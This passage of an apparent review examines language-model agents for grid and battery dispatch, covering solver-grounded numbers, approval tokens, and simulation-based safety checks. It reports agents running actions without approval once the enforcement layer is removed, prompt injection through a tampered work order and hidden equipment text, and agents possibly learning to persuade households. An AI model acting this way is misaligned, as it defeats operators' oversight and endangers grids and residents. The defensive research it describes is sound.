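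GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, mostly failed in the opposite direction, using little of the available power and leaving even more cars short. (The paper's text has both models exceeding the cap. Since Sonnet's average peak was only 28 kW, any breaches must have come on particular days.)

Newer models have the same difficulty with larger problems. Rojas and colleagues also asked three of them to calculate the flows on standard test networks without a solver. GPT-5.5's line flows were off by an average of 3 MW on a 14-node network and 99 MW on a 118-node network, where its predecessor, GPT-5.4, was off by 54 MW. GPT-5.5's voltages for the larger network were off by only 0.7%, but the power entering and leaving each node differed by 83 MW on average, which is physically impossible. When the models could call a solver, the error in the line flows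 fell to about 0.0025 MW.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAtlas*, asked eight models for a 24-hour plan covering five generators and 37 data-centre jobs, and totalled each plan's violations, which were unmet demand, surplus generation, line overloads and overfilled data centres. GPT-5.5 did best, with 446 MWh of violations, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst, with 5,234 MWh. The test covered a single day of high demand, so the ranking means little. GPT-5.5 answered in 14 seconds, not much faster than a solver, which typically needed 17 seconds to find the optimum for problems of this kind, though the slowest solve took 148 seconds. Training three small models on the solver's schedules and then on automatic scores cut their violations by 89% to 98%, but about 190 to 220 MWh remained.

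None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, and all of them barred models working alone from using tools. A capable model with access to a programming environment would probably write a program that calls a solver. The results are therefore evidence against asking a model for the numbers directly, but much weaker evidence about agents that use tools. Supporters of the strict view can reply that avoiding the worse design has very little downside. The charging agents took about 30 seconds to produce each day's schedule, while the solver alone took less than one second.

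### A rule for reporting numbers

Rojas and colleagues turn the argument into a "solver-grounded design rule", under which a system may report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check. The language model interprets the request, chooses the tool and explains the result. Separate software then checks that the result respects the physical limits and that the number in the model's answer matches the one the tool returned.

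Suppose an agent recommends that a trader sell 40 MWh between 18:00 and 19:00. The checking software confirms that the solver's output was also 40 MWh, that the battery can deliver this amount at no more than 50 MW, and that it holds enough energy. If the solver had returned 38 MWh, the software would withhold the recommendation and report a failure. The check has to be outside the model because a correct explanation doesn't guarantee a correct action. In tests of home energy agents, *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) reports models that explained a deadline correctly and then committed to a schedule that broke it.

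The rule gives less protection against errors in the solver's inputs. A wrong state of charge, like the one behind the 50 MWh sale, passes both checks unless the checking software reads the battery's charge independently.

It also can't do much where no solver exists, as in forecasting. Rojas and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash predict the output of wind turbines, which levels off near 1,500 kW, over the next 48 hours. When the prompt contained only the request, the forecasts were off by 1,031 kW on average. Adding some physical rules, condensed data and a weather forecast cut the error to 190 kW. A forecast can pass a check that every value lies between 0 and 1,500 kW and still be badly wrong. Battery schedules depend on price forecasts, which have the same problem.

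### When the model writes the problem

Even when a solver does the arithmetic, a language model can determine what the solver calculates. Hu and colleagues built a GPT-4 agent that turns a written description into a unit-commitment problem, which determines which power stations run in each hour. Software checks the model's draft for missing data, wrong units and impossible ranges. If the solver fails or the schedule contradicts the description, the model can attempt a repair up to five times. Typical faults include omitting the link between reserve and generation and misstating how fast a plant can change its output.

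The study reports success on every test scenario, with optimality gaps close to zero. But the gap measures only how close the solver came to the best answer to the problem as the language model wrote it. Hu and colleagues also checked the schedules against the original constraints. That check would expose a missing constraint, but a wrong objective could pass both tests.

*SemOPT* (2026) calls this kind of fault a semantic error, meaning that the program runs and returns a value but its mathematics doesn't match what the user meant. *OptArgus* (2026) lists dozens of ways this can happen, such as an inequality that points the wrong way or a sum over the wrong range.

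*NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often ten language models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, get the whole task right. It used general optimisation problems with the data in separate tables, and some values had to be calculated or predicted first. A model's program scored 1 if it found the correct optimal value, less if its value was off, and 0 if it did not run. The best model averaged 0.77. Irrelevant data barely lowered scores at first, but they fell once the tables included columns that resembled the right ones.

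A battery's data contain many such columns. Suppose the example battery holds 40 MWh at 18:00. The owner has sold 20 MW of reserve for the hour from 20:00, so 20 MWh must remain by then. The forecast price is $80 per MWh from 18:00 and $300 from 19:00, whereas yesterday's prices peaked at 18:00. Ignoring losses, the solver returns one of these schedules, depending on what the agent wrote:

| What the agent wrote | Schedule | Revenue | Left at 20:00 |
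|---|---|---|---|
| Correct problem | Sell 20 MWh from 19:00 | $6,000 | 20 MWh |
| Yesterday's prices in the objective | Sell 20 MWh from 18:00 | $1,600 | 20 MWh |
| "At most 20 MWh" left instead of "at least" | Sell 40 MWh from 19:00 | $12,000 | 0 MWh |

All three schedules are within the battery's physical limits, and the solver reports each as optimal. A software check that has its own record of the reserve commitment would block the sale of 40 MWh. It would not block the sale at 18:00, which earns $4,400 less than it should but breaks no limit.

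In the strict approach, engineers write and test the problem once, and the agent only fills in values. The charging agents worked this way and made no errors in reading the requests over the 20 days. But each new kind of request then needs an engineer.

### When the model picks the mode

In another arrangement, the model chooses a general strategy and an optimiser sets the power. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulated an aggregator with solar panels, a battery, electric cars and air conditioning. Every 30 minutes, a language model chose a conservative, balanced or proactive strategy for each resource. An optimiser then planned the power every five minutes and always kept it within physical limits.

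The schedules were thus physically feasible whatever the model chose, but they weren't always good. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices cost 2.85% more than running the optimiser with fixed settings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost 3.36% more. Choices by Qwen3-8B, a small model, cost 7.91% more than the fixed settings before it was trained on simulated results and 4.37% less afterwards.

In the study, conservative mode limits the battery's discharge to 70% of its rating. For the example battery, that would be 35 MW instead of 50 MW. In an hour when power sells at $300 per MWh and the battery has energy to spare, the owner forgoes $4,500 in revenue, even though the battery stays within all its limits.

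The same study tested a program that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and used no language model. When the program set the power directly, costs were 10.66% higher than with the fixed optimiser. When it chose modes and left the optimiser to set the power, costs were 1.92% lower than with the fixed optimiser.

Optimisers also outperformed a reinforcement-learning controller in *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (Hussain, Samar and colleagues, 2026), which used data from a real commercial site in Portugal to simulate a 200 kWh battery over the whole of 2023. An optimiser with perfect knowledge of each day's demand and sunshine saved €7,734, or 24.6% of the electricity cost. An optimiser that assumed each day would resemble the one before saved €7,675, or 99.2% as much. With the reinforcement-learning controller,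 the site would have paid €1,284 more than with no battery, even though the controller had trained on that same year.

Hussain and colleagues put the failure down to missing forecasts, too little training and a reward that counted only immediate costs. A better-designed controller might do well, and the result doesn't directly concern language models. The site was also an easy case for an optimiser, because its tariff was fixed in advance. Australia's grid batteries face unpredictable wholesale prices and fall much further short of the results possible with perfect foresight. The solver guarantees that the stated limits are met, but it can't guarantee that the forecast is accurate.

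### What solvers cannot read

Critics of the strict view reply that a solver can't read a list of alarms or an operator's message that the reserve matters more than profit tonight. Someone has to turn these into equations first, and this work is growing. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProOPF* that more renewable power forces operators to adapt the objectives and constraints of dispatch frequently and almost in real time. According to Rojas and colleagues, preparing data, setting up the problem and reporting the results take most of an expert's time, while the solver is fast.

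Keeping language models out of this work leaves it to people, who also make mistakes, as Kinect's offer in Finland showed.

Supporters can accept much of this, since their rule allows a model to read and explain. The rule is harder to apply when the model's reading determines a number the solver uses. Suppose a notice limits the example battery to 30 MW until Friday because of a faulty transformer. An agent that summarises the notice is only explaining it, but one that enters 30 MW in the solver has set a limit on dispatch. If it misreads the figure as 50, the solver may schedule the battery above 30 MW. Having a person type in the figure from the agent's summary satisfies the rule, but it prevents the error only if that person also reads the notice.

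## The case for having a person approve every action

Teams that build control-room assistants generally let an agent do more than the strict view allows. The agent may read notices, set up and run simulations, explain the results and draft instructions, as long as a certified operator approves each action before it takes effect.

One reason to have a person approve every action is that operators interpret alarms largely from experience and may know things that aren't in any database, for instance that a repair crew is running late. Another reason is that the approval step is outside the language model, so in principle it works equally well whether the model is good or bad.

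### From eGridGPT to the control room

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem that NREL's eGridGPT project set out to solve. An operator has eight monitors on average, plus the large wall displays, and someone has to work out which few alarms need a response. By the report's estimate, the Texas grid operator's control room receives about 1,000 alarms on an ordinary day and may have received more than 100,000 a day during the 2021 winter storm.

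In the proposed design, an operator asks a question, and the agent fetches current data and runs simulations. If a simulation shows one failure leading to others, the agent runs more simulations to look for a remedy, such as moving generation from one plant to another. A network twin, a software model of the grid, tests whether the remedy would work. The display then shows the operator several options to review and adjust.

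The project has moved slowly towards real control rooms. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm dashboard whose AI model runs on local computers, because utilities don't want to send control-room data to the cloud. The slides also list unsolved problems, including how the certification that human operators need would apply to an AI. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a similar system that takes all its numbers from established tools. Its developers call it a co-pilot that does not replace operators, and they tested it on standard network models.

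The Californian operator, CAISO, has gone further, though much of the evidence comes from its supplier, OATI. Writing for CAISO, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan expected the assistant to speed up the checking of maintenance requests if the prototype met its targets. In July 2025, staff were testing four agents one at a time, with time saved as the first measure of success, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. A senior adviser at CAISO said "I don't want to overhype it". An OATI vice president said that California would be the first state to actively manage power outages with AI. (Most of these "outages" are equipment taken out of service for maintenance, not blackouts.)

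Khuhro, writing for OATI, reports figures that a CAISO speaker presented in 2026. CAISO coordinates reliability for much of the western United States and receives over 700 new outage requests a day. Reviewing them takes staff about 40 hours, or roughly three and a half minutes each. Agents now analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes every night, and reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation before they decide.

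These figures describe speed, and Khuhro doesn't report how often reviewers overrule the agents or how often the agents miss a problem. When asked about missed events, the panel replied in part that the human reviewer is a second line of defence. Reviewers can catch those events only if they keep checking the requests that the agents did not flag.

PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, also holds that human operators should keep authority over it. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), rules out autonomous operation of the grid and calls the operator's discretion "more important than ever".

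### An approval system on a model of the Greek grid

Statements like these don't explain how software would stop an agent from acting without approval. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a system that does this and tested it on a network twin of the Greek transmission grid, with 35 nodes and 46 lines. Between the language model and the twin sits a layer of ordinary software that enforces four rules:

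1. Only tools on a fixed list can run.
2. No request can use more than a set number of steps, five by default.
3. No action with side effects runs without an operator's approval.
4. Every number that reaches the operator comes from a tool's results or from the checked request, and the layer inserts it.

Six of the nine tools on the list look up data or run a read-only simulation. The other three need approval. One of these simulates the loss of a power line, and the other two start new forecasts. None of the nine sends a command to equipment.

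Suppose an operator asks what would have happened if line 12 had failed at 18:00 yesterday.

1. The model writes a request in a fixed format, giving the name of the line-outage tool, the line and the hour. The layer accepts only two kinds of output, a tool request or a final answer, and treats both as data, never as code to run.
2. The layer checks that the tool is on the list, that the arguments are valid and that the request has steps left. An impossible date, for example, ends the attempt here.
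3. Because this tool needs approval, the layer pauses and shows the operator a prompt linked to an approval token, a code that works once. This token is valid only for this operator, this session, this tool and these arguments.
4. The operator confirms through the prompt. Typing "approved" into the chat does nothing, and neither does a message claiming that a supervisor has already agreed.
5. The layer checks the token, marks it as used and runs the simulation. Using the token again fails, as does using it for line 14. If the operator does nothing for 300 seconds, the default limit, the token expires.
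6. The layer labels each figure in the results and attaches its unit, time and source. When the model writes an answer, it can refer to a figure only by its label, such as F1, and the layer fills in the value. If the model writes a number of its own, the layer withholds the text and shows a plain summary of the results.

An audit log records every step, including blocked requests and expired tokens. After a mistake like the 50 MWh sale, it would show whether the agent had misread the battery's charge or received a wrong figure. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

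### What happened with and without the layer

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks. Most were ordinary questions or requests that needed approval, and others involved missing data, invalid requests or failing services. Fourteen were attacks, including false claims of authority and instructions hidden in an equipment description.

The main model was Mistral-Nemo, a small open model with 12 billion parameters. It went through the whole set five times and succeeded in 93.7% of the 590 runs. In a separate comparison, four small models each went through the set three times, for a total of 1,416 runs, and their success rates ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%. No run in either test broke a rule.

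In the 590 runs, the main model requested a tool that was not on the allowed list 15 times, and the rule layer blocked every attempt. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request, while the model itself took about two seconds.

Mylonas and colleagues then switched off one protection at a time and ran the tasks that depended on it.

| Protection switched off | Result |
|---|---|
| Argument checks | 18 of 36 invalid requests ran |
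| List of permitted tools | All 9 requests for unlisted tools passed, and failed only because no such tools existed |
| Approval | All 45 actions that needed approval ran without it |
| Step limit | 33 of 78 runs took more than five steps, and one made 14 tool calls |

With the whole layer removed, all 45 runs that needed approval once again went ahead without getting it. Only 39.2% of the answers had numbers that the tools' results supported. The model still chose the right tool 95.2% of the time, compared with 96.8% before, so it had not become much worse at understanding requests.

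The researchers had removed the only part of the system that could enforce approval, so the result of 45 out of 45 is less dramatic than it sounds. It still shows that the designers could not have relied on this model to stop and ask for approval. The finding of zero violations in 1,416 runs is also somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the runs repeat the same 118 tasks.

A larger limitation is that a test program, rather than a human operator, approved the proposals automatically. The study therefore shows that the system requested approval and enforced the decision, but it can't show that a person would have made good decisions.

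Some of the model's mistakes show what the person approving its actions would have to notice. In three of 60 runs, the model was asked to simulate the loss of two lines but proposed simulating the loss of only one. The layer held the proposal for approval, as it should, but a click would have authorised the wrong simulation. In other runs the model looked up the wrong data, such as the solar forecast when the question was about wind. The answer then contained a real figure, correctly labelled as solar, and an operator would have to read the label to catch the mistake. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test next whether people in a simulated control room notice such mistakes.

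The stakes were also low, since an unwanted simulation wastes only a little computing time.

### What an approval request should contain

An approval prompt that names the tool and its arguments is probably enough for a simulation, but a person approving an instruction to a battery needs more information. The table shows what a trader would need to see before approving the sale of 50 MWh from the example battery. The agent's figure for the stored energy is 60 MWh, but the battery actually holds 40 MWh.

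| Item | Example | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Sell 50 MWh at $80 per MWh, 18:00–19:00 | Wrong hour or quantity |
| Predicted effect | $4,000 revenue and 10 MWh left; if the battery holds only 40 MWh, a $10,000 imbalance charge | A risky sale that looks routine |
| Source and age of the data | Charge of 60 MWh: a forecast for 18:00, made at 11:40 | A forecast that the agent mistook for a reading |
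| Alternatives | Sell 40 MWh for $3,200, or sell nothing | A safer option that the agent passed over |
| Last moment to cancel | 17:00, when the sale becomes binding | Approval that leaves no time for a second look |

The first line should come from the exact arguments that the token covers. If the language model writes it, the trader may authorise an action that differs from the one described.

The predicted effect is most useful when it includes what happens if an important figure is wrong. Here, selling 50 MWh instead of 40 earns an extra $800 if the battery really holds 60 MWh and loses $9,200 if it holds 40. If p is the probability that it holds only 40, the larger sale is worthwhile when

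(1 − p) × 800 > p × 9,200

or when p is below 8%. (This ignores what the energy held back could earn later, which makes the smaller sale more attractive still.) A trader who sees only "$4,000 revenue" has no reason to do this sum.

In this example, the source and age of the data would reveal the agent's mistake. Control-room data refresh every 4 to 10 seconds, as Choi and colleagues note, so a figure from 11:40 is very old by late afternoon. On the panel Khuhro describes, a speaker from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that stale data can lead to invalid answers from agents and possibly to cascading failures. However, the source and age would not reveal an error in the charge reported by the battery management system itself.

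The person approving an action has a real decision to make when the agent offers several options. If it offers one, the person can only agree or start again, and a busy trader will often agree. eGridGPT displays several options, which is better in this respect, provided that the solver has simulated each of them.

Time limits on approval need more thought for batteries than for simulations. The Greek system's approval token lasts 300 seconds by default, which is as long as a dispatch interval in Australia. An operator who approves just before the token expires is approving a proposal almost five minutes old, and the control room's data will have refreshed at least 30 times since it was made. The token ensures that the action is the one the operator saw, but the grid may have changed since. A token for a setpoint could instead expire when the next dispatch interval begins, or the software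 could repeat its checks after the operator approves.

The screen should also state what happens if nobody answers. In the Greek system the simulation doesn't run, which is harmless, but a battery carries on with its previous schedule. Requiring approval for every action protects against wrong instructions but can also delay correct ones. If the example battery is charging at full power when the Australian price jumps to its cap, and an agent proposes to stop, each five minutes of waiting for an answer costs the owner about AU$84,600.

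With 288 dispatch decisions a day for a single battery, a trader would also struggle to give each request proper attention.

### When the approver is a household

Home batteries, electric cars and heating systems raise the same issue on a smaller scale. An aggregator that wants to use them for an hour or two needs approval from a resident who has no training and little to gain.

*Conversational Demand Response* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and colleagues, 2026) proposes using two agents, one for the aggregator and one for the household. The aggregator's agent requests a certain amount of power at a certain time. The household's agent calls an optimiser, which plans the home battery's day twice, once without the commitment and once with it. If the battery can't supply the full amount, the optimiser finds the most it can supply. The household's agent then tells the resident what the aggregator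 wants, how much the home can deliver, what effect this will have and what it pays. The resident can ask questions, request a different schedule or refuse, and the agent commits the battery only after the resident agrees.

In the demonstration, the aggregator asked for 3 kW from a 15 kWh battery between 17:00 and 19:00. At the study's rate of €0.20 per kWh, the household would receive €1.20, less the cost of recharging. Every exchange took less than 12 seconds. The household and its replies were simulated, so the study shows that the software works at a conversational pace, but not that residents would use it.

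A resident's refusal is also the aggregator's problem, because the aggregator may already have sold the power. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EnergyBridge*, distinguish the flexibility that is physically possible from what households authorise and from what they deliver. If Fᵢ is the amount by which home i could cut its demand, αᵢ the share that the household authorises and ηᵢ the share of this that it actually delivers, then

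possible = F₁ + F₂ + …

authorised = α₁F₁ + α₂F₂ + …

delivered = η₁α₁F₁ + η₂α₂F₂ + …

If 1,000 homes could each cut their demand by 2 kW, together they could physically provide 2 MW. If households authorise 70% of that, 1.4 MW is available, and if 90% of the authorised amount is delivered, the grid gets 1.26 MW. An aggregator that sold the full 2 MW would fall 0.74 MW short, even if its software had correctly calculated what every home's equipment could do.

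Wu and colleagues simulated homes in Tianjin and Berlin, with a language model playing the residents. They compared their agent with another, HEMA, and with three conventional controllers. Before each of 70 events, each system produced a figure for how much power it would free up. They counted a figure as accurate if the actual amount was within 20% of it.

| System | Households accepted | Accurate, when accepted | Accepted and accurate |
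|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyBridge agent | 71.4% | 90.0% | 64.3% |
| HEMA agent | 37.1% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| Optimiser with fixed rules | 22.9% | 93.8% | 21.4% |
| Optimiser that looks one hour ahead | 27.1% | 63.2% | 17.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.3% | 70.6% | 17.1% |

The fixed-rule optimiser predicted its deliveries best, but households rejected more than three-quarters of its plans. Even with the best system, the aggregator could rely on the promised delivery in fewer than two-thirds of events.

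A language model may be a poor substitute for a family, so Wu and colleagues also asked 584 people to play the residents and judge plans from three of the systems. They accepted 72.1% of the EnergyBridge agent's plans, 45.2% of HEMA's and 25.7% of those from the optimiser that looks one hour ahead. The language model had ranked the three in the same order, and its acceptance rates differed from theirs by 5.3 percentage points on average. The participants were still judging on behalf of an assigned character, and they did not have to live with the results, such as a warm room or a half-charged car.

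Wu and colleagues kept the physical plan the same and changed only what the agent knew or said about the household. Simulated residents accepted the plan 77.1% of the time when the agent had full information and gave a personal explanation, but 37.1% of the time when the explanation was generic. If wording alone can double the acceptance rate, a high rate is poor evidence that the plans are good, even though a good explanation may help people see that a plan suits them. An agent rewarded for approvals could also learn to persuade. This is another reason, in control rooms as well as homes, to have a solver rather than the agent supply the predicted effect shown on an approval screen.

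El Makroum and colleagues cite research showing that voluntary sign-up for such programmes rarely exceeds 20%, and that effort and a feeling of lost control are among the main reasons people stay out. Asking residents for approval gives them more control but takes more effort, so the researchers' design automates routine scheduling and asks residents only about requests from the aggregator.

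## The case for letting software approve actions by simulating them first

An operator or aggregator may have hundreds of batteries, too many for people to approve every dispatch decision. Supporters of automatic approval therefore argue that a physics check should handle routine cases. This check is software outside the agent that simulates each proposed action and blocks it if it would break a limit. Actions that pass take effect at once, and only those that fail go to a person. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, says researchers have converged on this arrangement, in which the agent plans and explains, solvers do the calculations, and a check with fixed rules decides what to release.

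The approval system built for the model of the Greek grid determines whether someone has authorised an action, whereas a physics check predicts what the action would do.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

The idea comes from runtime assurance, a branch of control engineering that deals with controllers too complex to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic design. A complex controller proposes a command, and a simpler monitor predicts whether the system would stay safe. If it wouldn't, a backup controller replaces or changes the command. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the backup, whatever the main controller is, even if it is a person.

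In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed to predict only the aircraft's path over the terrain, not what the pilot would do.

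*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses list sorting to explain why a simple program can guard a complicated one. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they can't verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. Another program then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is. This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

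On a power grid, too, finding a good switching plan is hard, but calculating whether a given plan overloads a line is routine.

The aircraft work also shows that a monitor has to predict what happens next, because a system can be within all its limits and already unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. Similarly, the example battery that sold 50 MWh while holding 40 kept its power, voltage and charge within limits until it ran empty. A check covering only the present moment or the next five-minute interval would have approved the discharge.

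False alarms matter too. The F-16 system's requirements put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Traders would be tempted to switch off software that keeps blocking profitable trades.

### How TwinGridShield releases or refuses a command

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) applies this design to an agent that operates a transmission grid. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so each command must pass through the following steps.

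1. The agent picks from a closed vocabulary of four commands: set a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a share of the customers at one node, or do nothing. Software rejects anything else, along with unknown equipment names and numbers out of range.
2. The check takes a read-only snapshot of the grid's estimated state and applies the command to that copy.
3. A network twin calculates the resulting flows.
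4. The check compares them with a list of limits. The network must stay in one piece, each line must stay within its rating and each generator within its range, and the disconnected load may not exceed a set amount, with a separate amount for critical customers.
5. If every limit holds, the command goes to the equipment. Otherwise nothing happens on the grid, and a person or a separately certified controller receives the list of broken limits.

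The calculation in step 3 is a DC power flow. Despite the name, it describes an alternating-current grid, in simplified form. It treats every voltage as nominal and ignores losses and reactive power. The power on the line from node i to node j is then

fᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ × (θᵢ − θⱼ)

where bᵢⱼ measures how easily the line carries power and θ is the phase angle, which says how far the voltage wave at a node runs ahead of a reference. The solver finds the angles at which the flows at every node match its generation and demand. These are linear equations, so the answer comes almost instantly.

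If x is the state of the grid, a the proposed action, f̂(x, a) the state that the twin predicts and S the set of states within all limits, the release rule is

G(x, a) = 1 if a has a valid format and f̂(x, a) is in S, and 0 otherwise

Only a command with G = 1 reaches the equipment.

Suppose two identical lines supply a town that draws 80 MW. Each carries 40 MW and can carry 60. Someone has tampered with a work order so that it tells the agent to open the first line to clear a diagnostic code. This is prompt injection, text in a document that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The agent complies, and its command passes step 1 because it has the right format and names a real line. When the twin simulates the command, the whole 80 MW moves to the second line, 20 MW above its rating. The check rejects the command and reports the overload to an operator. It would have done the same however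 the work order was worded, or if the agent had made the mistake without any tampering.

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside S, given three assumptions:

- every request to the equipment goes through the check
- the equipment carries out only released commands
- the twin predicts exactly the quantities that appear in the limits

Access controls can largely ensure that the first two assumptions hold, but only for routes that somebody has thought of. At Hornsdale, nobody had thought of a firmware update. The last assumption never holds exactly on a real grid.

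### What the trials measured

Rafy tested the check on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small network with 14 nodes and 20 lines. Half of the 1,000 trials simulated an attack, and in those 500 the proposed action was unsafe 421 times.

| Protection | Unsafe actions executed, of 500 trials under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Format check only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

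The format check stopped nothing because every unsafe command was correctly formatted. The text filter caught the crude attacks but missed those that used disguised wording or were hidden in a retrieved procedure. TwinGridShield stopped every unsafe command, blocked no safe ones, and took under half a millisecond in 95% of cases.

The test's design makes the zero less impressive. The proposals came from a random generator, not a language model. It was set to pick an unsafe action 84% of the time under attack, so the 421 doesn't measure how often a real agent would propose an unsafe action after reading a tampered document. The generator also drew its unsafe actions from the eight most severe, which leaves out most borderline cases. Most importantly, the test used the same DC model, with the same line ratings, to label actions as unsafe and to choose which ones to block. As Rafy acknowledges,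 the result shows that the program follows its own rule.

In a second, more informative experiment, the check kept its model, but the simulated grid differed from it. In one version, the actual load at each node was up to a given percentage above or below the measured value. In the other, every line could carry less than the model assumed. The table gives the unsafe-approval rate, which is the share of truly unsafe requests that a check approves.

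| Size of the error | Load measurements wrong | Real line ratings lower than modelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in the loads partly cancel out because some readings are too high and others too low, but errors in the ratings are all in the same direction. If the model rates a line at 100 MW and it can carry only 80 MW, the check will approve a flow of 90 MW.

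An operator who suspects such errors can lower the ratings in the model by 20%. The check will then refuse that flow of 90 MW, including on days when the line could carry 100. This raises the false-rejection rate, the share of truly safe requests that a check blocks, which was zero throughout Rafy's trials. (Matters get worse if the agent and the check rely on the same corrupted data, which is Xia's main concern.)

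These percentages apply only to unsafe requests, so the quality of the agent still matters. If one in a thousand of the battery's 105,000 decisions a year would break a limit, a check that lets through 5.6% of those would release about six unsafe actions a year, and one that lets through 30% would release about 32. An agent ten times as reliable would cut both figures to a tenth. Hobbs and colleagues likewise argue that runtime assurance in aircraft adds to confidence in the main controller and doesn't replace it.

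TwinGridShield also leaves out much that matters for batteries. Its DC power flow assumes nominal voltages, so it can't detect that a battery on a weak line is pushing the voltage too high. It also doesn't check sequences of actions, only one action against one snapshot. Two batteries behind a 45 MW transformer could therefore each get approval to discharge 30 MW if their requests arrived together. A practical version would have to count each approved action before checking the next.

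### What to do with an action that fails

Refusing an action makes sense when doing nothing is safe, but sometimes the grid is already outside its limits. Suppose three lines are overloaded and an agent finds an action that relieves two of them. Under Rafy's rule, the check must refuse the action because the third line would still be overloaded.

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) uses a more forgiving test. Its system tries to remove violations from a network. One agent plans a series of actions, such as switching lines, using batteries or disconnecting load. A second runs the plan on a copy of the network with a power-flow solver. A third checks whether the violations have gone and whether new ones have appeared. If the plan has not improved the network, the software rolls the copy back and the planner tries again. Because all this happens in simulation, a bad plan wastes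 only time, whereas the software could not undo a real battery's discharge.

Four of the six language models that Zhang and colleagues tried as planners solved every test case, on networks of up to 69 nodes. The two smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, solved 63% and 44%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. A more important safety concern is that the published algorithm stops after a set number of rounds and returns the network as it then stands, even if the plan still doesn't work. A real installation would therefore need a final check that can reject the plan. Rojas and colleagues rate Grid-Agent's explicit verification as only "partial". Grid-Agent's battery model also limits power but doesn't track state of charge, so a simulated battery could discharge indefinitely.

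Software can also shrink a plan until it fits the grid's limits. *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (Jadhav and More, 2026) simulates a neighbourhood in Budapest whose households trade electricity from solar panels and batteries. The language model sets only price limits, subsidies and carbon allowances, every six hours. After each hour's trading, the software tests the result with a full AC power flow, which does calculate voltages. If a voltage or a line is out of limits, the software multiplies all the planned flows by one factor between 0 and 1. It finds the largest factor that works by bisection, trying one half first, then three quarters if that fits or one quarter if it doesn't, and so on.

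Over one simulated winter day, there were no violations with the check and 55 without it. The check required 128 bus-hours of cuts, where one bus-hour is a cut at one node for one hour. Using a single factor is simple and fast, but it also cuts trades unrelated to the overload.

Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, change as little as possible instead. They simulate a rural network with wind and solar farms and 27.5 MWh of storage, run by a chain of three AI agents. One forecasts, one estimates the voltages, and a small language model sets the storage power and the cuts to wind and solar output every 15 minutes. A checking layer compares the agents' statements with the measurements and with a simplified grid model. For storage, it tests the power rating and the limits on the state of charge. If something looks wrong, it corrects the faulty inputs and asks the dispatching agent again.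 If the answer still fails, a solver looks for the setpoints closest to the agent's own that satisfy the storage limits and

lowest allowed voltage + m ≤ predicted voltage ≤ highest allowed voltage − m

where m is a safety margin. On the test network m came to 0.67% of the nominal voltage. Imagine the example battery on a line whose voltage is already 2% above nominal, where each megawatt of discharge adds another 0.1%. The agent proposes 50 MW, which would take the voltage to 7% above nominal. With a limit of 5%, less the margin, the voltage may rise to about 4.3%, so the solver would reduce the setpoint to 23 MW.

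Bahi and Masrur inserted about 126 faults per run into the agents' messages over 16 simulated days. The worst was a unit or scale error by the dispatching agent, the kind of mistake Kinect's critics suspected in Finland. Without protection, this error pushed seven nodes above the voltage limit.

| Method | Voltage readings out of limits | Charge limits broken, per run | Wind and solar energy cut |
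|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.0700% | 34.7 times | 30.1 MWh |
| Solver corrects every action | 0% | 0 | 50.0 MWh |
| Plain simulation check, then correction | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| GridAnchor | 0% | 0 | 32.7 MWh |
| Ideal controller that knows the true state | 0% | 0 | 30.0 MWh |

Correcting every action is safe but wastes energy, because the safety margin then applies even when nothing is wrong. GridAnchor's trained detector avoids most of that waste, but so does an ordinary power-flow simulation followed by the same correction, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. The margin mattered more than the detector. Without it, voltages went out of limits again in 0.014% of readings. It was also hard to set. A margin calculated from clean data covered only a third of the errors that arose when the solver had to correct an action, and the final margin was almost four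 times as large.

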